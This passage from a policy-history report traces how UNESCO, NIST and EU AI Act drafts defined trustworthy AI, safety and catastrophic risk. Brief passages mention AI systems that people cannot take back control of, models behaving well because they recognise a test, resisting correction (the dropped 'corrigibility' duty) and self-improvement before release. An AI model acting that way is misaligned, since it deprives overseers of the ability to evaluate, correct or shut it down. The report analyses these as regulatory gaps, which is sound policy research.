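| Long-term effect on people's sense of themselves | Challenge to human "experience and consciousness" | Challenge to human "experience and agency" | Same as September 2020 |
| Sharing code or datasets for transparency | Not usually | Possible where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable | Possible in cases of "serious threats" to human rights |

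UNESCO staff proposed the first list of values in *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation*, a working paper of 10 April 2020: human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. They discussed trustworthiness among the principles instead, as something societies need before they will accept new technologies.

The experts, who met online for six weeks, doubled the list. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (15 May 2020) includes trustworthiness as a value alongside human dignity, human rights, leaving no one behind, living in harmony and protection of the environment. Its definition focused heavily on people's attitude of trust: AI "should inspire, instead of infringing on, trust among people and in AI systems". A persuasive but unreliable system could also do this, but the experts added that people should have good reason for their trust.

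The consultation ran from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops. They produced more than 50,000 comments, or nearly 30 per contributor, so UNESCO must have been counting remarks on individual passages. The 24 experts had from August to early September to revise the text. With some 2,000 comments per expert, they can hardly have read them all, so whoever sorted and summarised the comments probably had considerable influence.

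In the September draft, the experts merged dignity with human rights, moved much of the material on inequality into a principle of fairness, and removed trustworthiness from the list of principles. They explained in the text that trustworthiness results from putting the principles into practice, so it belongs in an introductory paragraph that covers all of them. This made the concept clearer, since trustworthiness was now a property that a system has when it meets other requirements, much as in the HLEG's guidelines. Trustworthiness also lost its separate heading among the policy actions, which in May had been "Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI Systems".

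The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), a joint comment from UN agencies, comes closest to requesting the change. The agencies suggested a shorter list of values that would not overlap and would sit "on a relatively similar scale". That advice fits the removal of trustworthiness, which overlaps with all the other values, but the agencies did not single it out. They did not object to the word itself, since elsewhere they urged the experts to follow the UN Secretary-General's call for AI that is "trustworthy, human rights-based, safe and sustainable".

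The evidence that the experts used the agencies' comment is stronger on other points. The agencies wrote that safe and trustworthy AI depends on "sustainable, privacy-protective data access frameworks that foster better training of AI models". The September draft has almost the same sentence, with "secure" in place of "trustworthy". A phrase about technology providing "new means to advocate, defend and exercise human rights" also appears in both the comment and the September draft. Neither passage was in the May version. The experts also replaced "the elderly" with "older persons", as the agencies had asked.

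UNESCO, however, was in effect commenting on a text it was helping to write. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination lists UNESCO as the leader of the drafting group, and the UNESCO official who moderated the meeting on the comment also headed the department that supported the experts. Individual agencies also sent in their own comments, so the shared sentences may have reached the experts by more than one route.

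### "Long-term AI" and catastrophic harm

The May version contained one clear frontier-risk concept. Under safety and security, the experts recommended continuous support for research on the risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". They did not define long-term AI, but the word "realize" suggests they presumably meant much more capable systems that did not yet exist.

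In September, the experts moved the request for research into the section on policy and cut both phrases. Under the new wording, states should support research on "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies", which could mean research on better protection against hacking. In the safety principle itself, the UN agencies' sentence on access to training data replaced the passage that had mentioned catastrophe.

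There is no known testimony about this deletion, unlike the HLEG's fight over its paragraph on general AI. The UN agencies did not ask for it. If anything, they leaned towards keeping the sentence, since they wanted a text that would stay relevant to "unanticipated emerging technologies". Another respondent may have objected to the sentence, or the experts may have removed a phrase they had never defined. UNESCO's covering note gives totals but no names, so it does not show whether CSER or any similar group took part or defended the sentence.

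The experts had also written in May that AI could in the long term challenge the human sense of "experience and consciousness", adding that this was "not yet the case". The September text replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and dropped the words "not yet the case". The new wording is less speculative and in one way more urgent, because software can affect people's sense of agency without being conscious.

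None of the three versions mentions general AI, misalignment or self-improvement. All three discuss control, but as something that people hand over on purpose. In each, "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". The drafters did not consider a system from which people could not take back control, the case that worried the OECD's governments in 2024. UNESCO's states had finished their text a year before ChatGPT was released and two years before the UK summit.

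### Negotiation among states

The September draft went to governments, and 48 member states and two observers sent written comments by the end of the year. UNESCO's staff worked these into a new draft in January and February 2021. Delegates from 102 states then met in two formal sessions, in April and June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records this stage in unusual detail. The April session covered only a small part of the text, so delegates met informally for more than 40 hours between the sessions to consider over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The chair, a Kuwaiti diplomat, got them to agree to consider only substantive amendments.

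The states kept the structure of four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, and argued mainly about how much the text would require of them. The September draft gave people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was behind a decision. Some states wanted to keep to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the final wording is that people "should be fully informed". Russia proposed that states apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and the others agreed, although several thought this was already understood.

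States also removed several long lists, arguing that lists are never complete and soon go out of date. Delegates moved one of these, a passage in the preamble that cited the HLEG's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and the OECD principles, to an annex of the rapporteur's report. Iran wanted to delete it entirely because it saw no consensus on what the cited documents said. As a result, the adopted recommendation cites neither of the texts that had made "trustworthy AI" a standard term.

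The paragraph on trustworthiness changed too. The September draft had specified monitoring by governments, companies and independent civil society. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published version of the text states adopted on 23 November 2021, calls for "thorough monitoring by the relevant stakeholders as appropriate". This may be another case of shortening a list, but it lets a government decide that independent groups are not relevant. The rapporteur did not record who proposed the change.

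This gap is typical of the record. Most countries appear in it because they lost an argument and asked the rapporteur to note their position. Japan, for example, did not want to rule out legal personality for AI systems, a ban that had been in the text since May 2020. Singapore worried that sharing code and datasets could damage privacy and security. The report therefore covers failed proposals well but successful ones unevenly, since those were usually adopted by consensus without a named author.

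Some changes at this stage strengthened the text. The experts had required that humans make the final decision in matters of life and death, and the adopted version extends this to decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group that had commented on both earlier drafts, welcomed a clearer relationship between ethics and human rights. Delegates had also wanted this, and insisted that human rights law come first.

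The principle on proportionality also gained the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Two years earlier, the HLEG's members had been unable to agree on calling anything a red line. Governments, which are the most likely to do both, had now accepted something close to a red line, though the text is voluntary and says only "should." The rapporteur did not name the sentence's sponsor, and no state asked to have an objection noted.

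## 2021–2023: the US AI Risk Management Framework

The US framework began with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 and gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. NIST was to choose common definitions of a dozen aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, privacy, fairness, bias and ethics, that would apply in every sector.

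NIST began the process in July 2021 with a request for information and promised to post every reply unedited (NIST, 2021). It published a concept paper on 13 December 2021, a first draft on 17 March 2022, a second draft on 18 August 2022 and version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

### From twelve items to seven

NIST already had a list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI when it asked for comments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, quoted it in its September 2021 *Response to the request for Information*: accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and mitigation of harmful bias or of harm from misuse. Transparency, fairness and accountability made up a separate group of principles. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) has no such list.

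The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) sorts twelve elements of trustworthy AI into three classes. Designers control technical characteristics directly and can measure them with standard tests. Socio-technical characteristics depend on how people use and perceive a system, and NIST thought that no automated process could measure them yet. Guiding principles are broader social values. The second draft, published five months later, dropped the classes and merged the twelve elements into seven.

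| First draft, March 2022 | Class in the first draft | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy; reliability; robustness | Technical | Valid and reliable | Same |
| Safety | Socio-technical | Safe | Same |
| Resilience or machine-learning security | Technical | Secure and resilient | Same |
| Accountability; transparency | Guiding principles | Accountable and transparent | Same |
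| Explainability; interpretability | Socio-technical | Explainable and interpretable | Same |
| Privacy | Socio-technical | Privacy-enhanced | Same |
| Managing bias | Socio-technical | Fair, and bias is managed (third on the list) | Fair, with harmful bias managed (last on the list) |
| Fairness | Guiding principle | Merged with managing bias | Merged with managing bias |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, counted this among the most significant changes and noted that NIST no longer placed any characteristic above the others. But in January 2023, NIST made validity and reliability a necessary condition for the rest. This makes some sense, because a medical system that gives wrong diagnoses isn't trustworthy even if it explains them clearly.

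The text on fairness changed along with its heading. In March, NIST wrote that even when a system passes the statistical tests of fairness, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". In the August draft, NIST replaced this with the point that a system with its biases under control may still be unfair, for example if people with disabilities cannot use it. This correction is useful, but it treats unfairness as something a developer can repair. NIST's 2021 list had "harmful bias", the headings of both drafts had only "bias", and version 1.0 restored "harmful". The OECD made the same addition to its principles in 2024. The wording may change again, because the White House told NIST in 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

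A few of the August changes match notes that Chris McClean of Avanade, an IT consultancy, wrote in the margins of NIST's first draft. He wanted a clear distinction between security, which prevents attacks, and resilience, which keeps a system working through them. He also objected that the passage on safety seemed to cover only physical harm. In August, NIST called security and resilience "related but distinct" and added psychological harm to its definition of safety. McClean may have influenced these changes, but the only evidence is timing, and his point about security is common in his field. In his notes on the second draft, he complained that the heading "privacy-enhanced" sounds like a marketing slogan, but NIST kept it.

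The passage on accountability became weaker because it spread responsibility more widely, which makes it easier for each party to blame another. In March, NIST wrote that individual operators and their organisations "should be answerable and held accountable" for what their systems do. In August, it asked readers to consider "the shared responsibility of all AI actors", from designers to deployers.

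### Definitions from international standards

The August draft was the first to use definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness published in 2022. NIST quoted its definitions of four terms and adapted its definition of resilience.

| Term | NIST's own wording, March 2022 | Wording credited to ISO/IEC TS 5723, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correctly capturing a relationship "that exists within training data" | Closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true" |
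| Reliability | Consistently generating the same results, within acceptable statistical error | Ability to perform "as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions |
| Robustness | Minimum sensitivity to "variations in uncontrollable factors" | Ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances" |
| Safety | Absence or minimisation of failures or conditions that make a system dangerous | Not causing harm, or endangering life, health, property or the environment, "under defined conditions" |

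Under the March wording, a model that closely matched a false pattern in bad data counted as accurate, and one that always gave the same wrong answer counted as reliable. Neither model would qualify under the new definitions, which came from international standards. Companies that already followed those standards could also use the framework without learning a second set of definitions.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted NIST to align with more standards. Its comments on the second draft listed further candidates, including a standard on AI risk management that ISO and IEC expected to publish in the same month as version 1.0. But standards committees work mostly out of public view, so each definition that NIST imported brought wording from a closed procedure into an open one. A commenter who disliked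 that wording was now challenging an international standard as well as NIST.

NIST used its own wording for the contested items (fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and privacy). It also did not adopt the vocabulary's definition of trustworthiness, which is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can verify. In the August draft, NIST called trustworthiness "a social concept" that is greater than the sum of its parts, and said that the importance of the characteristics in any one guidance document depends on the situation.

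The phrase "under defined conditions" in the safety definition matters for frontier risk because the developer usually defines the conditions. A model can meet the definition in every condition on the developer's list and still do something dangerous outside it. The definition of robustness helps a little, because NIST added that a robust system should minimise harm to people even in an unexpected environment. Neither definition covers a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Version 1.0 narrowed the safety definition again, keeping the clause about endangering life, health, property or the environment but dropping the one about physical and psychological harm.

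NIST also borrowed its definition of an AI system. The March 2022 draft defined AI systems as "algorithmic processes that learn from data". The August draft adapted the OECD's 2019 definition and an ISO standard to describe a system with "human-defined objectives". NIST removed "human-defined" in version 1.0, more than nine months before the OECD did the same.

### What the commenters wanted

NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* lists 106 entries, its *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists 90, and its *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists 76. These counts slightly overstate how many organisations took part. For instance, the Association for Computing Machinery's policy committee appears twice on the first-draft list, under two versions of its name.

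Companies and trade associations commented in large numbers throughout, and Google and Microsoft are on all three lists of commenters. OpenAI is listed only for the first draft. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replied to the 2021 request and commented on the second draft. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, first commented on the second draft, after NIST had settled on seven characteristics. The Future of Life Institute commented at every stage up to the first draft but is not on the list for the second.

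The trade body's comments were mainly about aligning the framework with standards its members already knew, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group that had also replied in 2021, focused on people affected by automated decisions. EPIC (2022) credited NIST with important progress in covering risks to racial equity, then urged it to prioritise "meaningful accountability". This was a reasonable request, given what had happened to the accountability passage between March and August. Version 1.0 lists accountability before transparency, but the framework was voluntary and nobody could hold a company to it.

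The Future of Life Institute proposed two new items, generality and loyalty. Generality measures how wide a range of tasks a system can perform. The institute argued that more general systems need more demanding tests and are more likely to behave unexpectedly. It defined loyalty as how far a system serves or adopts the goals and interests of its user. A financial adviser has a legal duty to put the client first, but an AI adviser might quietly serve the company that built it. In its comments on the first draft, the institute doubted that anyone could call a system trustworthy if it had a strong conflict of interest or manipulated its users.

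NIST adopted neither. Loyalty would have partly addressed the question of whose goals a system pursues, which the best-known lists leave out. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, tried to address the same question by proposing a guiding principle on alignment with human values, but by August NIST had dropped the guiding principles. GovAI also suggested a separate characteristic for misuse and abuse. NIST had included harm from misuse in its 2021 list but not in the first draft's list. The second draft covers hostile use under resilience, which concerns protecting the system from attackers and includes little about protecting other people from a user who wants to do harm.

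Researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley, several of them connected to its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, were the most persistent commenters, submitting at all four stages according to UC Berkeley's letter on the second draft. Their first submission, UC Berkeley (2021), sorted AI risks into three groups: risks to democracy and security, risks to human rights and well-being, and global catastrophes. This combination was unusual, since most of the groups worried about catastrophe and most of the groups worried about rights sent separate letters. Aryeh Englander and I-Jeng Wang (2021) told NIST to reach out to AI safety researchers rather than wait for letters.

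### Where the "catastrophic risks" wording came from

The Future of Life Institute wrote in September 2021 that a major challenge was evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". The framework's concept paper repeated that phrase three months later. Both texts then name the same two priorities, the "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" of AI and the alignment of ever more powerful advanced systems.

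NIST copied a passage from the Future of Life Institute's letter with small cuts. It kept "catastrophic" but cut "existential" from the institute's phrase "catastrophic or even existential risks", and it shortened "advanced or general AI systems" to "advanced AI systems". The passages are too similar to have been written independently. They could share a common source, but NIST had the institute's letter and stated that the concept paper incorporated input from the request. This is the clearest case of a comment shaping an official text in the drafts of the EU, OECD, UNESCO or US frameworks.

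The Future of Life Institute welcomed the concept paper in *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), but NIST dropped the paper's two lines on catastrophic risk and the alignment of advanced systems. The first draft, published two months after the comment deadline, mentioned neither topic. NIST did not explain the cut. One possible reason is that, according to the draft, NIST had designed the framework to respond to new risks "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance". Another is that the two lines were not practical enough. In June, four Berkeley researchers published guidance on high-consequence AI risks (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), which reported that NIST had indicated it needed practical guidance on catastrophic events to replace high-level principles.

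Several commenters asked NIST to restore the idea. The Future of Life Institute cited the page and line of the concept paper where it had appeared. GovAI wanted more emphasis on "catastrophic risks to society". The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) made a similar argument, which its author had also sent to NIST in an anonymous comment. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had already asked for attention to such risks in 2021.

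NIST used the phrase again in its second draft, in August, in a passage on how much risk an organisation will tolerate. It advised that where a system presents the highest risk, including cases where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently mitigated". This advice was new, and NIST kept it in version 1.0.

Comments explain part of the change. In its letter on the first draft, the institute asked NIST to put catastrophic risk back and give clear guidance on when to stop development. It also proposed language to show that switching off a system might be temporary. The single sentence in the August draft covers all three requests, with the word "until" addressing the third.

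NIST had already raised the idea of stopping, however. Its concept paper said that an early assessment might lead an organisation "to stop development or to refrain from deployment", and the institute's letter echoes those words. The March draft noted that for some risks the question is whether anyone should build the system at all. The other two triggers in the August sentence, imminent harm and severe harm that is already occurring, have no counterpart in the institute's letter. NIST probably took its existing idea and added the word "catastrophic" because several commenters had complained of its absence. The evidence is good that the commenters as a group influenced the wording, but only moderate that any one of them did.

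The Berkeley paper by Barrett and others could also have influenced the framework, since it came out between the two drafts. It recommended that ordinary risk assessments include factors that could lead to catastrophe. But the paper's current text dates from 23 February 2023, four weeks after version 1.0, so wording the two share could have come from either.

In version 1.0, NIST kept the advice to pause but applied it to "unacceptable negative risk levels" instead of the highest risk. The pause now lasts until the organisation has sufficiently "managed" the risks, while the August draft used "mitigated". "Managed" is looser, because the options for managing a risk in NIST's first draft included transferring it to someone else or accepting it.

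The advice also depends on the organisation's own judgment, because NIST does not define "catastrophic" and declines to prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It measures risk by combining an event's probability with its consequences, so a developer that thinks a disaster is very unlikely can conclude that there is no catastrophic risk. The HLEG's section on trade-offs has the same weakness.

Two other traces of frontier risk survived. One is the first draft's recommendation for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. NIST presented this as ordinary risk management, two years before the OECD added a similar clause because of worries about loss of control. The other is the institute's list of four adjectives for extreme risks. In version 1.0, NIST paired each with its opposite, writing that AI risks can be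 long-term or short-term, likely or unlikely, systemic or local, and large or small in their impact. The sentence therefore applies to any risk.

### Whether a general framework should single out extreme risks

NIST had defensible reasons for writing the sentence that way. Congress had asked for definitions that work in every sector, and most of the organisations on NIST's comment lists would never build a system capable of causing a catastrophe. A hospital or an insurer that buys a prediction tool needs help with bad data and biased results. Companies can ignore a voluntary framework without penalty, so every page that seems irrelevant to them makes them less likely to use the rest. Any list of dangers also goes out of date. The second draft allows for special cases through profiles, which are supplements that apply the framework to one sector or technology.

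The neutrality argument is weaker than it looks, because NIST did single out one kind of harm. It gave bias its own heading, divided it into three categories and referred readers to a separate publication on the subject. It had good reason to, since biased systems were already hurting people. But after doing this for bias, NIST could not say that it never singles out particular harms. It had to argue that catastrophe deserved less attention, and it could have made that case in 2022 from the evidence then available.

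The Future of Life Institute's first comment also answered the claim that extreme risks concern only a few laboratories. It pointed out that small effects add up when companies deploy a product on a huge scale. If a recommendation system radicalises 0.1 percent of its users, almost nobody will notice a problem in testing, but a platform with a billion users would radicalise a million people. Such risks come from everyday products, and a company that examines one user or one decision at a time will miss them.

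General-purpose models pose a different problem. The framework's first step, Map, is to establish a system's intended purpose, users and setting, but the developer of a large language model knows only some of these. The Future of Life Institute told NIST in 2021 that the framework must not depend on developers being certain how people will use or misuse a system. This objection applies to lesser harms as well as catastrophes, and it became more relevant when OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before version 1.0 appeared.

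NIST advised companies to fold AI into their general risk management. McClean, who had no particular interest in catastrophic risk, warned in his comments on the first draft that company risk programmes exist to identify risks to the company. Adding AI to them would probably lead businesses to protect their own assets before users or the public. This problem is worst for extreme risks, because the larger the harm, the more of it falls on people outside the company.

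On balance, the case for generality justifies keeping detailed guidance on extreme risk out of the main text, but not leaving the subject out altogether, as NIST did in March 2022. One sentence of advice plus a detailed supplement would have suited both sides, but version 1.0 included only the sentence. The Berkeley centre wrote a supplement for general-purpose AI, and NIST published a companion on generative AI in 2024.

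Nine months after version 1.0, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) judged in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that NIST's framework, together with other researchers' additions, was the most ready to use as a base for managing risks from the most capable models. Those additions had only begun to cover catastrophic risks. They wanted NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, to decide which of the framework's activities matter most for such models and then write specific measures for those activities. NIST's information security catalogue contains about 1,000 such measures in 20 families, but Ee and colleagues found no equivalent for AI.

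## 2021–2024: definitions in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, two years after the HLEG published its guidelines. To become law, the proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. The Council settled its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. Negotiators for the three institutions reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

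The Act regulates AI by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, requires transparency about some others, and imposes no specific requirements on the rest. Its definitions therefore determine who has obligations. A company has none under the Act if its software falls outside the term "AI system". Developers of models with "systemic risk" have duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

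### "AI system"

The European Commission's original proposal defined AI by the techniques used to build it. Annex I listed three groups: machine learning; approaches based on logic and stored knowledge, such as expert systems; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Software built with any of these counted as an AI system if it could pursue human-defined objectives and produce outputs that influenced its surroundings. The Commission could update the list without a new law. The third group was very broad, since route planners use search and many spreadsheets use statistics.

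In November 2021, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021) narrowed the definition of an AI system. It required a system to work out how to reach its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". The stated purpose was to exclude "more traditional software systems". A year later the Council dropped the annex listing AI techniques and removed statistical approaches from the definition.

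| Version | Objectives | What makes it AI | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "human-defined objectives" | Software that uses a listed technique | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| Council, December 2022 | A given set of objectives | Infers how to reach them, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | The same |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A "machine-based system" with "varying levels of autonomy" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
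| Final law, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

GALA's lawyers were only partly right to explain Parliament's version as an alignment with the OECD's definition. "Machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy" come from the OECD's 2019 text, but Parliament wrote "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" five months before the OECD adopted both phrases. Either the OECD followed Parliament or, more probably, both were working from an OECD draft in circulation among governments. The accompanying recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but is not binding, calls for close alignment with "the work of international organisations", which could include unfinished work (European Parliament, 2024). The OECD said it switched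 to "physical" to align with other international processes, which fits both explanations.

The final definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), is the OECD's November 2023 text with small changes in word order. It restored "content", which Parliament had removed from the list of outputs on the theory that generated content is a kind of prediction. That theory is defensible as an account of how language models work, but it does not help a company find out whether the law covers its image generator.

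As in the OECD text, dropping "human-defined" left room for a goal that nobody chose. Parliament's recital adds that a system's goals need not match its "intended purpose" in a particular setting. This probably refers to the difference between what a system is trained to do and how it is used, since "intended purpose" is the Act's term for the use a provider has in mind. For example, a chatbot trained to predict text may be sold to answer customers' questions. The recital could also describe misalignment, but that reading is less likely.

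The negotiators also made a small edit to Parliament's explanation of autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human controls", replacing "human controls" with "human involvement" in the final recital. The later wording is more accurate for most products, because a system that runs without human involvement may still be under human control. It also removes a hint that EU law regards every AI system as slightly out of control.

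One recital in Parliament's text distinguished AI from "simpler software systems", but the next warned that Bayesian estimation and decision trees might also leave legal gaps. The Commission settled much of this in its February 2025 guidelines, which split the definition into seven elements and gave examples of systems outside it, including basic data processing, classical rule-of-thumb methods and simple statistical predictions. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but most of what the third group of Annex I would have covered in 2021 is now outside the law.

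### "Trustworthy"

The idea of applying the HLEG's requirements according to risk predates the Act. On the day the guidelines came out, the European Commission endorsed all seven requirements in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and noted that they created no new legal obligations. It also wanted people to apply them in proportion to the possible harm. An app that suggests an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses cancer, so it could have lighter supervision.

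The Commission's 2021 proposal turned several of the requirements into binding articles on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk systems. It did not define "trustworthy". The recitals used the word for both an ambition for Europe and the result of a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before its provider sells it.

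Parliament wanted principles that covered every AI system, so its Article 4a required all operators to "make their best efforts" to follow six of them. These were the HLEG's seven requirements without accountability. Parliament gave no reason for the omission, but its members may have thought that a law with fines already made operators accountable.

The article was weaker than it looked, because its second paragraph specified that the principles could apply "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". High-risk systems would satisfy the principles by meeting the existing requirements. The third paragraph might have had more effect, because it required European standards bodies to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives" when they wrote technical standards for high-risk systems. Companies that follow those standards are presumed to comply with the law, so a principle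 that shaped a standard would have influenced the work of engineers who never read the Act.

The negotiators removed the article and put its contents in recital 27, which refers to the HLEG's guidelines and lists all seven "non-binding ethical principles". The recital keeps Parliament's definitions of six of them nearly word for word. Accountability, the seventh, is back on the list but has no definition, presumably because the drafters had none to copy. The recital encourages companies and standards bodies to take the principles into account as appropriate, and the Act provides for voluntary codes of conduct for anyone who wants to go further.

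The negotiations were closed, so it is not known who insisted on the change. The Council's position had no such article. The recital also begins by calling the risk-based approach the basis for binding rules, which suggests the change was made because even a mild duty on every operator does not fit a law that leaves most AI unregulated.

Parliament changed the Act's stated purpose. The Commission's first recital was about the internal market. Parliament moved the market further down and opened with promoting "the uptake of human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". In the final text (Council of the EU, 2024), the market comes first again, and the phrase about uptake follows in the same sentence. As in the OECD's preamble, the aim is for people to use AI, provided it is trustworthy.

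### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Three researchers at Oxford, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022), called this use of the word inadequate. In the published version, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), they contend that the EU chose to understand the trustworthiness of AI "in terms of the acceptability of its risks", so a system counts as trustworthy once its remaining risks are acceptable.

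The Act's rule on risk management supports their reading. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until those that remain are "judged acceptable", but the 2021 proposal did not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider usually does, because Parliament and the Commission both wanted companies to carry out most conformity assessments themselves. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports that Laux and his co-authors object to this technocratic approach, in which developers ultimately determine whether AI is trustworthy, and would prefer a more participatory one.

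The researchers also object that people's trust does not automatically follow a risk assessment, so they see a danger that actual trust will not match trustworthiness. For example, a welfare office may reasonably accept the remaining risk of a program that flags possible fraud and makes few errors. But a claimant who has had bad experiences with the office, and who had no say in what counted as acceptable, has no more reason to trust it than before.

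A reasonable defence of the Act is that inspectors can check whether a provider tested for a hazard and reduced it, but not whether a system deserves trust in some fuller sense. The EU has long regulated machines and toys through such checks. *Beyond trustworthy AI*, although itself a criticism, also bears on the second objection. It observes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal concerning human trust, and if that is so, the Act cannot fail at producing it. But EU institutions advertised their approach as a way to build trust. The Commission wrote in 2019 that it "strengthens citizens' trust", and Parliament's recitals referred to "the need to build trust". The criticism therefore applies more to what the lawmakers promised than to what they enacted.

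The first objection is more serious for extreme harms. Parliament added a definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the final law kept it. A provider can estimate that probability for a cancer test from cases, but for a catastrophe that has never happened it has to guess, and it has a commercial interest in guessing low. NIST's framework has the same problem, though nobody relies on its result for permission to sell.

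### From general-purpose AI to systemic risk

The 2021 proposal had no rules for models that can do many things. High-risk status depended on a system's intended purpose, and a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been available since 2020, had no single purpose. Over the next three years, drafters used three different terms for such technology.

| Version | Term | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
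| Commission, April 2021 | None | None | None specific to such models |
| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Provider intends it for generally applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition | High-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | "trained on broad data at scale", with general output and many possible uses | Risk reduction, testing by independent experts, documentation, registration |
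| Final law, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | "Significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| Final law, 2024 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | Also model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

The Council's November 2021 compromise specified that offering a general purpose system did not in itself bring anyone under the Act, so the duties would fall on whoever adapted the system for a high-risk use. By December 2022, the governments had reversed this and wanted high-risk requirements for the systems themselves, unless the provider ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. They adopted that position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but had drafted it well before. General-purpose AI therefore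 entered the drafts before ChatGPT, contrary to a common belief, although ChatGPT made the issue more pressing.

Parliament took the term "foundation model" from researchers at Stanford University, who coined it in 2021 for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Parliament's recitals distinguish these from "simple multi-purpose AI systems", which are easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. Providers of foundation models would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks they could not remove. Parliament also defined "large training runs" as those that need computing power "above a very high threshold", but left a new AI Office to work out the number.

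Parliament's draft would have required providers to achieve appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout a model's life. In alignment research, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Requiring corrigibility was about as close as any draft of the Act came to a binding rule on loss of control. But Parliament did not define the term, so a company could have argued that it meant only that engineers can fix mistakes. The word is so rare outside the field that someone who knew the research presumably suggested it. Negotiators later removed the term.

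The final law replaced the single category with two. Providers of all general-purpose models have basic duties. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this if training used more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. When negotiators agreed on the threshold, the Commission expected it to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

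Systemic risk means a risk that is specific to those high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition covers both a pandemic made with a model's help and discriminatory bias in a widely used model. People with quite different concerns could support it, which may be one reason it passed.

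The two tests for systemic risk will diverge, because the capability test moves as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it, which it may do without a new law. The Act also leaves a gap before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are put on the market, and a recital exempts some purely internal uses. Self-improvement would begin in this gap, since a laboratory can have its strongest model work on the next one long before it sells either.

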